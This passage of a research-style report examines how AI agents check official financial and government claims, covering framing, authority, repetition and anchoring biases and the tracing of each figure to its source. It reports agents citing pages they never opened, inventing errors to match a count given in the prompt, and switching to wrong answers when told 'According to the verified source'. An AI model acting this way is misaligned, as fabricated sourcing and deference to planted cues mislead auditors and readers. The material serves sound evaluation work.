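| Liabilities + equity | 350 + 250 | 350 + 260 |

The extra $10 million appears as profit on the income statement, and as a receivable and equity on the balance sheet. On the cash flow statement, the increase in receivables cancels out the higher profit. The figures all agree, so a program or model that checks only for agreement would find nothing wrong.

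Panda makes the same point about real fraud, which typically involves coordinated changes that keep the statements consistent. Each planted error in these tests, however, changes one figure and leaves the rest alone. High recall on these errors is therefore evidence that an agent can find isolated mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the agent can detect deception.

A checker would need evidence that the company does not control to expose the false sale, such as a confirmation from the customer or a bank record of the payment. An agent with only the filing can report that the company's statements agree with the chief executive's revenue figure and with each other, but not that the sales took place. The agent should word a failed check just as carefully, because a wrong XBRL tag or a misplaced minus sign can break an accounting identity even when nobody meant to deceive.

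## How framing, authority and repetition shift the verdict

An agent that looks beyond a company's filing for evidence will also find press coverage, much of which repeats the company's announcement. An agent checking claims by a mayor or a federal agency has the same problem. This coverage can shift the verdict even when the agent already has the right record.

### Four effects

Suppose an agent is checking the mayor's claim that road repair spending rose 20%. It has the city's ledger, in which payments fell 2.7%, and an article headlined "Mayor delivers 20% boost for roads". The article could affect the verdict in four ways.

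- *Anchoring* is a shift toward a number seen earlier. The agent gets 20% from the budget and stops there, because the result matches the headline.
- *Framing* is the choice of words and emphasis, which can favour one side without any false statement. If the article calls the unspent $12 million "careful scheduling", the agent may dismiss the gap between the budget and the ledger as a detail.
- *Deference to authority* means accepting a statement because of who made it. The article quotes the city's finance director, so the agent treats the 20% as settled.
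- *Repetition* can pass for corroboration. The agent finds the 20% in ten articles and counts ten confirmations.

One article can contribute to all four problems, but they need different remedies. For example, hiding the mayor's number from the agent would reduce anchoring, but it would not stop the agent from giving ten copies of a press release more weight than one ledger.

### Fifty copies of the Declaration

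In January 2026 the National Archives (2026) announced that a plane would carry founding documents around the United States. One exhibit was a print of the Declaration of Independence from a plate by the engraver William Stone. The press release called it "one of only about 50 known engraved copies". Fox News' *Rare and original American founding documents to fly on Freedom Plane* and Miami radio station 99 Jamz's *Freedom Plane* repeated the figure in nearly the same words.

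The release left out the word "parchment". About 50 of the parchment copies survive, according to Colonial Williamsburg, a museum that owns one. In the 1830s, Stone used the same plate to print many more copies on thin paper for a series of history books. The New York Review of Books gives the initial order as 4,000 and suggests that the final run was closer to 1,500. The Archives had reported the paper printing in its own magazine fourteen years before the release. *Finding the Stones* (Nicholson, 2012), an article by one of its conservators, puts the printing at "a few thousand" and cites an 1839 payment to Stone for the work.

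The release dates the exhibit to 1823, and its figure of 50 is right if "engraved copies" is read charitably to mean only the parchment copies of that time. The fault is that the release doesn't state this limit. An agent would not notice the omission by comparing the figure with other pages that also give 50.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, came across the error while using several AI models to list anniversary events. Its post, *The Declaration Of Independence, NARA & The Limits Of "Authoritative" AI Search*, reports that the models consistently returned excerpts from the release as the definitive answer. The post doesn't give the number of queries or the models' names, so it illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is.

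Journalists call it *circular reporting* when accounts that look independent all come from one origin. Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources could have made different mistakes. If ten reporters each counted the surviving copies separately, and each had a one-in-ten chance of error, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten copied the release, the chance that they were all wrong would be the chance that the release was wrong.

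An agent should therefore count the separate origins of a claim instead of the pages that repeat it. Shared wording, an identical rounded figure and phrases such as "officials announced" suggest that articles have a common origin. If the agent traces several articles to one release, it should count them as one source, and in an audit that release is usually the claim being checked.

### Which source wins a conflict

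Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how models choose between sources when nothing else favours either side. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a budget. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible tables. Thirteen open-weight models had to say which version was correct. Because the entities were fictional, they could not know the answer from training.

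Each model answered once without source labels and once with them. If *P*(A) is the probability that the model gives to the version in table A, its preference for the source of table A is

preference = *P*(A with source labels) − *P*(A without source labels).

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 50% without labels. If this rises to 62% when table A is labelled as coming from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favour an answer because of its position.

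Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Favouring government agencies is often reasonable. Civil registries, which were among the fictional agencies, are a good source for a birth date. But this preference is risky when an agent is auditing the government's own claim. The mayor's press office and the city's ledger are both government sources, so the preference does not help the agent choose between them. If the contrary evidence comes from a contractor or a resident, it favours the mayor. Provenance levels that rank a source only by its issuer have the same weakness.

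The right answer in this experiment was that the tables could not settle the question. When the researchers added that option, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, and most of the others gave it less than 50%. Adding source labels made little difference for most models. Eleven models kept the same ranking of sources, so being forced to choose does not fully explain their preferences.

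The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting version from social media, which they presented in three ways. Repetition reversed the ranking of the two sources.

| Social media version | Average change in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 |

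When two tables gave the social media version, all 13 models switched to it, even if both tables came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models still preferred the government's version. The switch depended mostly on how often the text appeared rather than on how many people made the claim. An agent that loads ten articles based on one press release into its context recreates the conditions that caused the switch.

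The models are small or old by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current agents. But the comparison between one table and two isolates the effect of repetition unusually well.

### "According to the verified source"

Newer models also defer to sources that sound authoritative. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, switched to the wrong answer on 45% to 88% of these questions. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before.

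In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion caused the fewest switches and the "verified source" note caused the most, though both endorsed the same wrong answer. A press office can easily add a word like "verified", but the word is not evidence unless the agent can find out who did the verifying.

Developers already train models not to agree with whatever a user tells them, but this may not fix deference to documents. In most of the models, the verified source caused more wrong answers than a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra also found a pattern in the models' internal activity associated with each kind of endorsement, and tested the effect of removing it. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut them by 11 and 42 points, respectively. An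 evaluator who only tests whether an agent defers to its user could therefore miss deference to documents, which matters more in an audit.

These rates probably overstate the danger for an agent that has a record to check. The models could compare the note only with their memory, and changing a remembered answer when a reliable source disagrees is often sensible.

Naming a source can also change how a model rates an argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a preregistered study with 2,976 ratings from five chat models and an automated evaluator. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average of 0.36 out of 1 when the text attributed it to the antiwar group CODEPINK, and 0.64 when the text attributed it to the College Republicans. The same model gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. A fixed preference for one group cannot explain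 the first gap, because the gap almost vanished when the argument changed. Loi favours the explanation that the model marks down an argument that does not fit its source, but the study did not isolate this cause. GPT-4o and the automated evaluator showed only small effects.

In an audit, this could mean that the same ledger calculation carries less weight when it comes from an opposition politician than when it comes from a city accountant. Loi argues that a model should judge the evidence itself if it can inspect it directly. If it has only someone's word, who is speaking and what they stand to lose by saying it are relevant. For example, a finance director who admits that road payments fell has less obvious reason to invent a fall than a rise. But Loi warns that a concession can be a persuasive tactic, so even an admission needs checking.

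### Anchoring on a number

An official claim often contains the number that the agent is supposed to check. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) shows how strongly a number in the instructions can affect a result. In its test, ErrorBench, six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven known errors. One prompt understated the number of errors by two, and another overstated it by two.

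GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the number of errors they reported by 3.3 to 3.7 on average in response to the four-error difference between the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs by only about 0.2 and 0.1. The Gemini models still missed two to three errors per passage under every prompt, so their stable counts don't make them better checkers.

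Some models reached the stated number by inventing errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt stated that there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, including four spaces that were not in the text. An auditor who tells an agent to find "the six problems in these accounts" could get six flags whether or not six problems exist.

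Even telling the models the true number of errors did little to improve their corrections. In a further test on 83 passages, it raised a score for the number of errors by 0.22 on average, but a score for making the right corrections by only 0.04, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang notes that the models may simply have followed the instruction to find a certain number of errors, so the experiment does not prove that they anchor as people do.

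Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ruled out much of that explanation by using numbers with no bearing on the question. They put a sentence about a slot machine, containing a number, before each of 100 factual questions. For comparison, they replaced the number with a neutral string. All four models' answers shifted toward the numbers. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options and a high number raised it by 20%. In the Llama equivalent, the shifts were only 6% and 2%. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, likewise found that anchoring was common but uneven in six small, older models.

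Knowing the right answer does not necessarily protect a model from anchoring. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that models were less susceptible when they were more confident, whether or not they were right. An agent may therefore be most vulnerable on the figures auditors care about, such as a mid-sized city's road payments last month, because it learned nothing about them in training. Reading the ledger should justifiably raise the agent's confidence, but these experiments did not give the models a record to read.

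### Commentary beside a full record

A press article can favour an institution while getting every figure right. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models slant factual text toward an institution's goal, counts amplifying good facts, softening bad ones, adding reassurance and hedging adverse evidence as favourable techniques. For example, the sentence "The city is on track to deliver its record $48 million road programme" doesn't contradict a ledger that shows $36 million in payments, so an agent that checks only the numbers would find nothing wrong.

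*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how such material affects an agent that also has the underlying document. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in roles where an agent must judge material that others supply.

In one role, agents decided whether an AI conference should accept a paper. They could read the full paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review supported it. In a control version, most reviews were detailed and supported the actual decision. Agents also judged each paper without the reviews or reply, which gave a baseline for how often they disagreed with the conference.

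| Share of decisions | Ordinary prompt | Prompt listing the role's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the vague majority | 48% | 28% |
| Made the same choice from the paper alone | 31% | 34% |
| Sided with the detailed majority (control) | 99% | 91% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the vague reviews raised the share of decisions against the conference by 17 percentage points, even though the agents had the paper. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores barely changed the result, so the effect came from the review texts. The effect varied widely between models. GLM-5.3 sided with the vague majority in 71% of cases, 47 percentage points more often than when it had only the paper. Claude Opus 5 did so in 20% of cases, no more often than with the paper alone. The conference's decision is only a reference point, since it may itself have been wrong.

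The agents did much better when they could check a statement directly. In a second role, they wrote rulings on 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers changed one procedural fact in a lawyer's argument, such as which way the lower court had ruled, but left the case record correct. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the false fact. Some of this success may come from memory, because the models could have learned about these real cases in training.

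Together, the two results suggest that press coverage is most dangerous when the verdict requires judgment. An agent with the ledger is unlikely to report that the city paid $48 million just because an article says so. But a favourable article is more likely to influence whether the agent decides that "spending" can reasonably mean the budget, or that a $12 million gap is serious.

In a third role, agents wrote parliamentary reports from witness statements, to test whether they kept the limitations of the evidence they cited. Each statement included two limitations, such as a small sample. Under the ordinary prompt, agents dropped both from 47% of the claims they cited. Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as dropping a limitation, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the 47% figure. An agent that drops "provisional" from a spending figure makes an official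 claim look better supported than it is.

### Evidence that verdicts hold steady

Biased material does not always change the verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system that writes an imaginary article about each claim and uses it to search for real documents. They tested three versions on 500 claims, telling the system to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides. About half of the documents it retrieved differed between versions, but the share of claims receiving each verdict differed from the system's usual result by at most four percentage points.

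This result suggests that a biased search does not always produce a biased verdict, possibly because the different documents contained the same key facts. However, the researchers compared totals, which can hide changes to individual claims. If 30 verdicts moved from "refuted" to "supported" and 30 moved the other way, the totals would be identical. The study also introduced the bias in the search, and did not have the final step read a slanted article beside a record. It used only Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to write at least some of the supporting text for 94 of the 500 claims, so the favourable version was weaker than intended.

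A stable verdict can also mean that the model made little use of the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs* (2026) identifies cases in which a model's verdict stays the same after the researchers remove the evidence for it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters still reached a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims when it had only evidence written for other claims. Thirty-three of those verdicts matched the ones it gave with the proper evidence. A larger model reached a definite verdict on only 21 claims. Both models abstained on most claims, so they ignored the evidence only in a minority of cases.

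Ignoring the retrieved documents does not seem to explain most of Bakke and Heggelund's result either. When their model judged the claims from memory alone, it agreed with the full system on only 31% of them, so the documents evidently did affect the verdicts. Changing which documents the system found still had little effect on the totals.

### A paired test for press framing

These studies use trivia, fictional tables, grammar, conference papers and court cases. None of them tests press framing directly by adding a news article to a budget or ledger and measuring how the verdict changes.

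An evaluator could use a paired test to measure how framing shifts the agent's verdicts. The agent checks each claim against the same records in two separate sessions, one of which also includes an article that favours the institution. In an invented example with 100 false claims, the agent rejects 88 without the article and 71 with it.

| | Rejected with the article | Not rejected with the article | Total |
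|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without the article | 68 | 20 | 88 |
| Not rejected without the article | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The agent's recall falls by 17 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain this, the evaluator can use *McNemar's test*, which compares two results for the same items. It sets aside the 77 claims where the article made no difference. If the article had no systematic effect, the 23 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like 23 tosses of a fair coin. Here 20 went against the correct verdict and three went toward it. The test statistic is

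(20 − 3)² / (20 + 3) = 289 / 23 ≈ 12.6.

If the article had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. With so few changes, an exact calculation is better. The chance that 23 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 3, in either direction, is 1 in 2,048. The article almost certainly made this agent worse, but how much worse is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in recall is about 8 to 26 points.

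McNemar's test detects only whether verdicts change more often in one direction than the other. If 20 verdicts had changed each way, the statistic would be zero even though the article was associated with 40 changes. The evaluator should therefore report the number of changes in each direction, and also run the version without the article twice, because agents can give different answers to identical inputs. The test also assumes that the claims are independent, so a hundred claims from one mayor's speech would provide much weaker evidence than a hundred from different cities.

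"Not rejected" combines two outcomes that an auditor would want to separate. If the article moved 20 verdicts to "not enough information", the agent became too cautious, but if it moved them to "supported", the agent endorsed false claims. The test also needs true claims paired with critical articles, since an agent that learned to reject everything would get a perfect score on false claims.

To find out which effect caused the changes, the evaluator can vary one feature of the article at a time.

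| Effect | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Includes the claimed 20% | Leaves the number out |
| Framing | Favourable wording | Neutral wording with the same facts |
| Authority | Attributes the claim to the finance director | Attributes it to a resident |
| Repetition | Ten copies of the article | One copy |

Rewording a claim can accidentally change its meaning. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), researchers had a model restate 191,817 claims in five styles and check whether each version kept the same true-or-false question. About 97% of the authoritative versions passed, but only 81% of those that appealed to a consensus. Without such a check, an evaluator could mistake a reasonable response to a different claim for a framing effect.

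### Remedies

The most obvious precaution is to have the agent read the records before the coverage, but none of these studies tests this in an audit. Some evidence suggests that order alone has little effect. In a small test on 30 papers, Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that 45% of decisions followed the majority when the detailed review came before the three vague ones, compared with 53% in the usual order. With the prompt that listed the agent's duties, the order made no difference.

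In a stricter version, the agent would write down its reading of the claim, its calculation and a provisional verdict before it sees any article. It could then change the verdict only by citing a record. This is also untested, but it would at least let an auditor see when and why the verdict changed.

Withholding coverage altogether would go too far. In another part of the study by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, the agents saw two detailed reviews and two vague ones. When the detailed reviews supported the conference's actual decision, the agents made that decision in 86% of cases, compared with 69% when they saw only the paper. A good article can similarly lead an agent to a contract amendment it had missed. The agent should then cite the amendment instead of the article.

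Better evidence supports merging repeated accounts. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, putting two agreeing sources into one table reduced the average shift from 33.9 to 6.2 points. In an audit, software could group articles that share an origin and show the agent one copy with a list of the outlets that carried it. This is harder than removing exact duplicates, because reporters rephrase press releases and sometimes add facts of their own. The software should keep those additions, since they may be the only independent evidence.

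Instructions help but don't fully solve the problem. Listing the agent's duties cut the share of decisions that followed vague reviews from 48% to 28%, but it also made agents less likely to follow a majority with good arguments. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original ranking of sources.

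The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in conflicts between a government source and an unlabelled one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government, which is at best a mixed benefit for an audit. The training also worked on kinds of source it had not included, but the researchers do not know whether it would work on realistic documents.

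Kumar and Chopra reduced deference more directly by removing the internal pattern associated with authority. Agreement with wrong sources fell by tens of percentage points in four of five open-weight models, and they detected no loss of accuracy on two general tests. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a newsroom or audit office using a commercial model does not have. Removing the pattern could also make an agent less responsive to sources that deserve trust.

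To limit anchoring, Yang recommends leaving the expected number of errors out of the prompt. CEDAR applies the same principle to official claims by hiding the claimed figure while a model writes its query. Asking a model for several estimates instead of one is less dependable. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that this did not consistently reduce bias in tests with anchors 50% above the truth or a third below it, which were attributed either to a random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source".

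A model could also rewrite an article in neutral language before the agent reads it. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) treats recognising a slant and undoing it as separate abilities, so a model that recognises a slant may still fail to remove it. A slant can come from who appears responsible for an action or which fact comes first, and replacing a few loaded adjectives may not change either. It is simpler to extract the article's factual statements, record who made each one, and look for a primary record that could confirm it.

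The agent's verdict should still depend on the record, whatever remedy an evaluator chooses. The training method in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs* teaches a model to abstain when the evidence is missing. An evaluator can apply the same idea without training by removing the ledger and running the check again. If the agent still returns "contradicted", it did not need the ledger to reach that verdict, and its stability in the paired test is weak evidence that it can resist a misleading article.

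## Tracing each figure in an agent's report to its source

An agent can reach the right verdict and still cite the wrong evidence. Suppose it correctly reports that the city's road payments fell 2.7% to $36 million, but links to the adopted budget. A reader who follows the link will find $48 million and may conclude that the mayor was right. An auditor who has to defend the verdict will need to repeat the search.

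The *provenance* of a figure is the path from the report back to the place in the record it came from, such as a page, a table cell or a database query. Checking it means answering three separate questions:

1. Does the source exist, and did the agent open it?
2. Does the source contain the figure?
3. Does the figure there mean what the report says it means?

The link to the budget fails because $36 million isn't in that document. If the agent had written that the city paid $48 million, the reader would find that number in the budget, but as an authorised amount, not a payment.

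### Citations to unopened pages

A link in an agent's report doesn't prove that the page exists or that the agent opened it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, 5% to 18% of cited links did not work and 3% to 13% of cited links were invented. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that Luna 5.6, an OpenAI model with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The model may have taken some of what it wrote about the other pages from excerpts in the search results, but an excerpt can easily omit a table's heading or a footnote.

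*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running the model MiniMax-M3, that wrote a paper on how much rating agencies disagree about companies' environmental and social records. The agent gave six agencies' ratings of Volkswagen and cited a page on the company's website as the "primary source", but its log shows that it never requested that page. It had tried two other addresses on the site, one 15 times and the other 10 times, and every attempt failed. The ratings must have come from search results or the model's memory. The agencies disagreed more about Volkswagen than about any other company in the dataset, so the agent's main comparison depended on these ratings.

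Even a logged visit doesn't prove that the agent read anything. When a website answers a request, it returns a status code, and 200 means success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) fetched thousands of pages with a simple program and found that 20.9% of those returned with this code lacked their main content. Some were error messages or tests to block bots, and others were empty frames that a browser would have filled in. Software classified the pages, and a review of a sample suggested that it somewhat overcounted the unusable ones. A few simple checks, such as measuring the length of the text, caught 86% of the unusable pages in the reviewed sample, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. An agent should run such checks before it concludes that a government page does not mention a contract.

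Pages also disappear. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that cited an official government website from memory. The site had been shut down by the time the researchers tried to open it, so nobody could check whether the page had supported the model's statement.

### Why a matching number proves little

An obvious way to check a figure is to search the source for it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on papers written by AI research agents. Nine agents had each run experiments on 15 open scientific problems and written up the results. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's check for research integrity. The agents' saved files suggest that most of the bad numbers had a cause other than fabrication, although commentators tend to describe such failures that way.

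The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After they excluded settings and other numbers that were not results, 158 came from the source the paper described and 53 did not. Only six of those 53 were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else.

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
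| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different test |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was supposed to beat |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | The 1.57 seconds that one step took |

Searching for the value misses most of these mistakes. The researchers accepted a number if any result file contained it, allowing for rounding. On papers set aside for the final test, this method had a *specificity* of 13%, meaning it rejected only 13% of the claims whose source was wrong or missing. Those papers contained just 14 such claims, but the result was similar in the larger sample, where the method accepted 50 of 53.

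Many of these matches are coincidences. Suppose an agent's files contain 2,000 unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of them rounds to a particular three-decimal figure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

To measure the problem in real files, the researchers changed the last digits of each reported number so that it was certainly wrong. The altered number still matched something 88% of the time. A city's accounts contain thousands of amounts, and officials tend to round the figures they cite, so a search for "48" in a long budget document could easily find the wrong line.

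Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the matching number in the files:

score = shared words / √(words in either place × words around the claim)

If nine words surround the claim, the file's label has four words, and three words appear in both, the score is 3 / √(10 × 9) ≈ 0.32. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the claim only if the claim's own number scores higher than all of them.

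One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and the checker matched it to 0.87487 in a field named "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported an experimental result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

The table compares both methods with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same passages as the human annotators.

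| Method | Accepted, source right | Accepted, source wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 94% |
| Strict checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

On the held-out papers, 27 of the 29 numbers that the strict checker certified were right, but 19 of the 31 it did not certify were also traceable. The sample deliberately included many certified claims, so it overstates the share of traceable numbers that the checker certifies. After adjusting for this, that share is only about a third. A figure marked "not verified" therefore needs a person to check it and should not be assumed false.

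The checker would need changes before it could handle public accounts, because it relies on exact wording. That suits files where an agent has named its own results, but the checker would miss a ledger entry worded differently from the report. A language model would probably find the match. The two methods also work well together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted and that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 were right.

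### NumTrace's provenance record

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents preserve the meaning of the numbers they take from company filings. The 540 questions cover financial statements, the deferred pay that companies owe their executives, and the shareholdings that large investment managers report to the SEC on Form 13F. Each agent searched a fixed collection of 2,163 documents and wrote a short report with citations.

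The researchers' software then created a five-field record for each number. In the table, the agent for the invented city wrongly reports that the city "paid $48 million for road repair this year".

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The exact position of the number in a saved document | The road repair line of the adopted budget |
| Stated binding | The entity, measure, period, unit and scope that the agent gives the number | The city, payments, this year, $ million, all road repair |
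| Reference binding | The same details for the number printed at that position | The same, except that the measure is the approved budget |
| Derivation | Whether the agent copied the number or calculated it, with the formula and a source for each input | Copied |
| First visible stage | The first logged step that disagrees with the right answer | Extraction, where the agent's notes call the $48 million a payment |

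The last field helps a developer locate a fault, but the error may have started earlier than the log shows.

The software uses the record to give three verdicts:

- *Value* passes if the digits and any arithmetic match the source.
- *Binding* passes if the number refers to what the agent says it does.
- *Support* passes if the source is an original filing that no later version has replaced, and it backs both the number and its meaning.

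One question asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a Form 13F, so the answer passed the value check. But it failed on binding and support, because 256 was the number of shares held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". Its rate is the share of checked numbers that pass the value check but fail the binding check.

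| Agent | Passed value | Passed binding | Right number, wrong account | The same, Form 13F only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 34.3% |

Most of the agents' failures, including 82% of Claude's, fell into a category that covers miscopied numbers, correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and misread units. The agents rarely miscopied a number. In one case of misread units, Claude turned $542 into "$0.54 million".

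Group totals were the hardest for the agents. When a question asked for the combined holding of several related managers, fewer than half of each agent's numbers passed the binding check, compared with at least 87.8% for questions about one manager. Half of the wrong-account errors on group totals repeated one manager's own holding. An agent adding up government contracts with HEICO's companies could likewise report one company's contracts as the group total, even though every figure it cited would be in the database.

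The group results come from only nine groups. The agents could run only six keyword searches per question, each returning five passages. In a separate test, searches of this size found all the evidence needed for only 57% of the questions. An agent that can browse freely might do better.

Fixing 18 kinds of mistake in the scoring software raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed. An audit office that builds a similar checker should compare the checker's verdicts with a person's before attributing errors to the agent. The office also won't have reference answers like NumTrace's, which the researchers derived from filing rules. For a new claim, someone has to work out the binding from the record's headings, units and notes. XBRL tags supply part of it for company accounts, but a city's PDF usually has no equivalent.

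### Grounded and true

A figure can match its source in value and meaning and still be false if the source is wrong. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whether a claim is *grounded* separately from whether it is true. A claim is grounded if the agent's *trace*, the log of what its tools returned, supports it. The agent's own reasoning does not count as support. An auditing model then judges whether the claim is true, and looks for outside evidence if the trace is not enough.

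The ICE contract shows how the two can come apart.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The agent opens the corrected entry and reports an $8 million ceiling | The agent opens the 2022 entry and reports $8 billion |
| Not grounded | The agent recalls $8 million without opening the database | The agent recalls $8 billion without opening the database |

Zhou and colleagues gave 230 real financial requests to 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. With GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of claims were true but ungrounded, while only 0.9% of responses contained a claim that was both ungrounded and false. Testing only whether claims were true would therefore overstate how well GPT-6 Astra's claims were grounded. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a harness called Pi, only 1.48% of claims were true but ungrounded, but 41.7% of responses contained a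 claim that was both ungrounded and false.

Treating every ungrounded claim as false would also be a mistake, because between 43% and 91% of these claims were true, depending on the combination. In an audit, the agent should look for a record that supports an ungrounded figure and remove the figure if there is none. A grounded but false figure is harder to catch, because exposing it requires a later or independent record.

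An agent can have the right evidence in its trace and still not use it. When the model Kimi K3 analysed the toy company Pop Mart, its tools returned data showing that the share price had fallen about 17% since the start of 2026, but the model reported a rise of 16.6%. The similar size suggests that the model lost a minus sign. The auditing model marked the claim as ungrounded and false.

The harness strongly affected how well agents documented their answers. In a comparison of three models in three harnesses, the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in the rate of true but ungrounded claims, and the model explained 8.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool calls in 56.5% of its responses in one harness and 5.7% in another. An audit office should therefore test the whole system it plans to use, since results for the same model in a different harness may not apply.

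### Rare errors in long reports

A low error rate per figure can still leave many reports with an error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. Each agent received the company's official documents for the quarter and was told to use nothing else. Software then compared 77,272 claims in the memos with those documents.

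| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with at least one | Contradicted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

If each of a memo's *n* claims had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Codex, the formula gives 68%, far above the actual 36.9%, because Codex's errors clustered in fewer memos. For Claude Code, it gives 47%, closer to the actual 40.6%.

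Spot checks often miss isolated errors. If a memo has 50 claims and one is wrong, a reader who checks ten at random has a 20% chance of finding it. Before an audit office publishes a report that accuses someone, it should trace every figure the verdict depends on.

In 132 cases, Codex wrote that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents, an error the other agents almost never made. Its memo on Home Depot described comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%.

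People reviewed 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 188. The draft leaves blank the results of a similar review of claims the software had marked as verified, so readers can't tell how many errors the software missed. The software also left 5% to 11% of each agent's claims unresolved. The shares of affected memos may therefore be too low.

### What an audit record should contain

A usable record lets someone who distrusts the agent repeat the check without its help. The example covers one sentence from a report on the invented city.

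| Minimum content | Example |
|---|---|
| The statement as the report words it | "Payments for road repair fell 2.7%, to $36 million" |
| The document's issuer, title, version and address | City finance department, year-end accounts, final version, with a link |
| The time of retrieval and a saved copy | The PDF as downloaded on March 3 |
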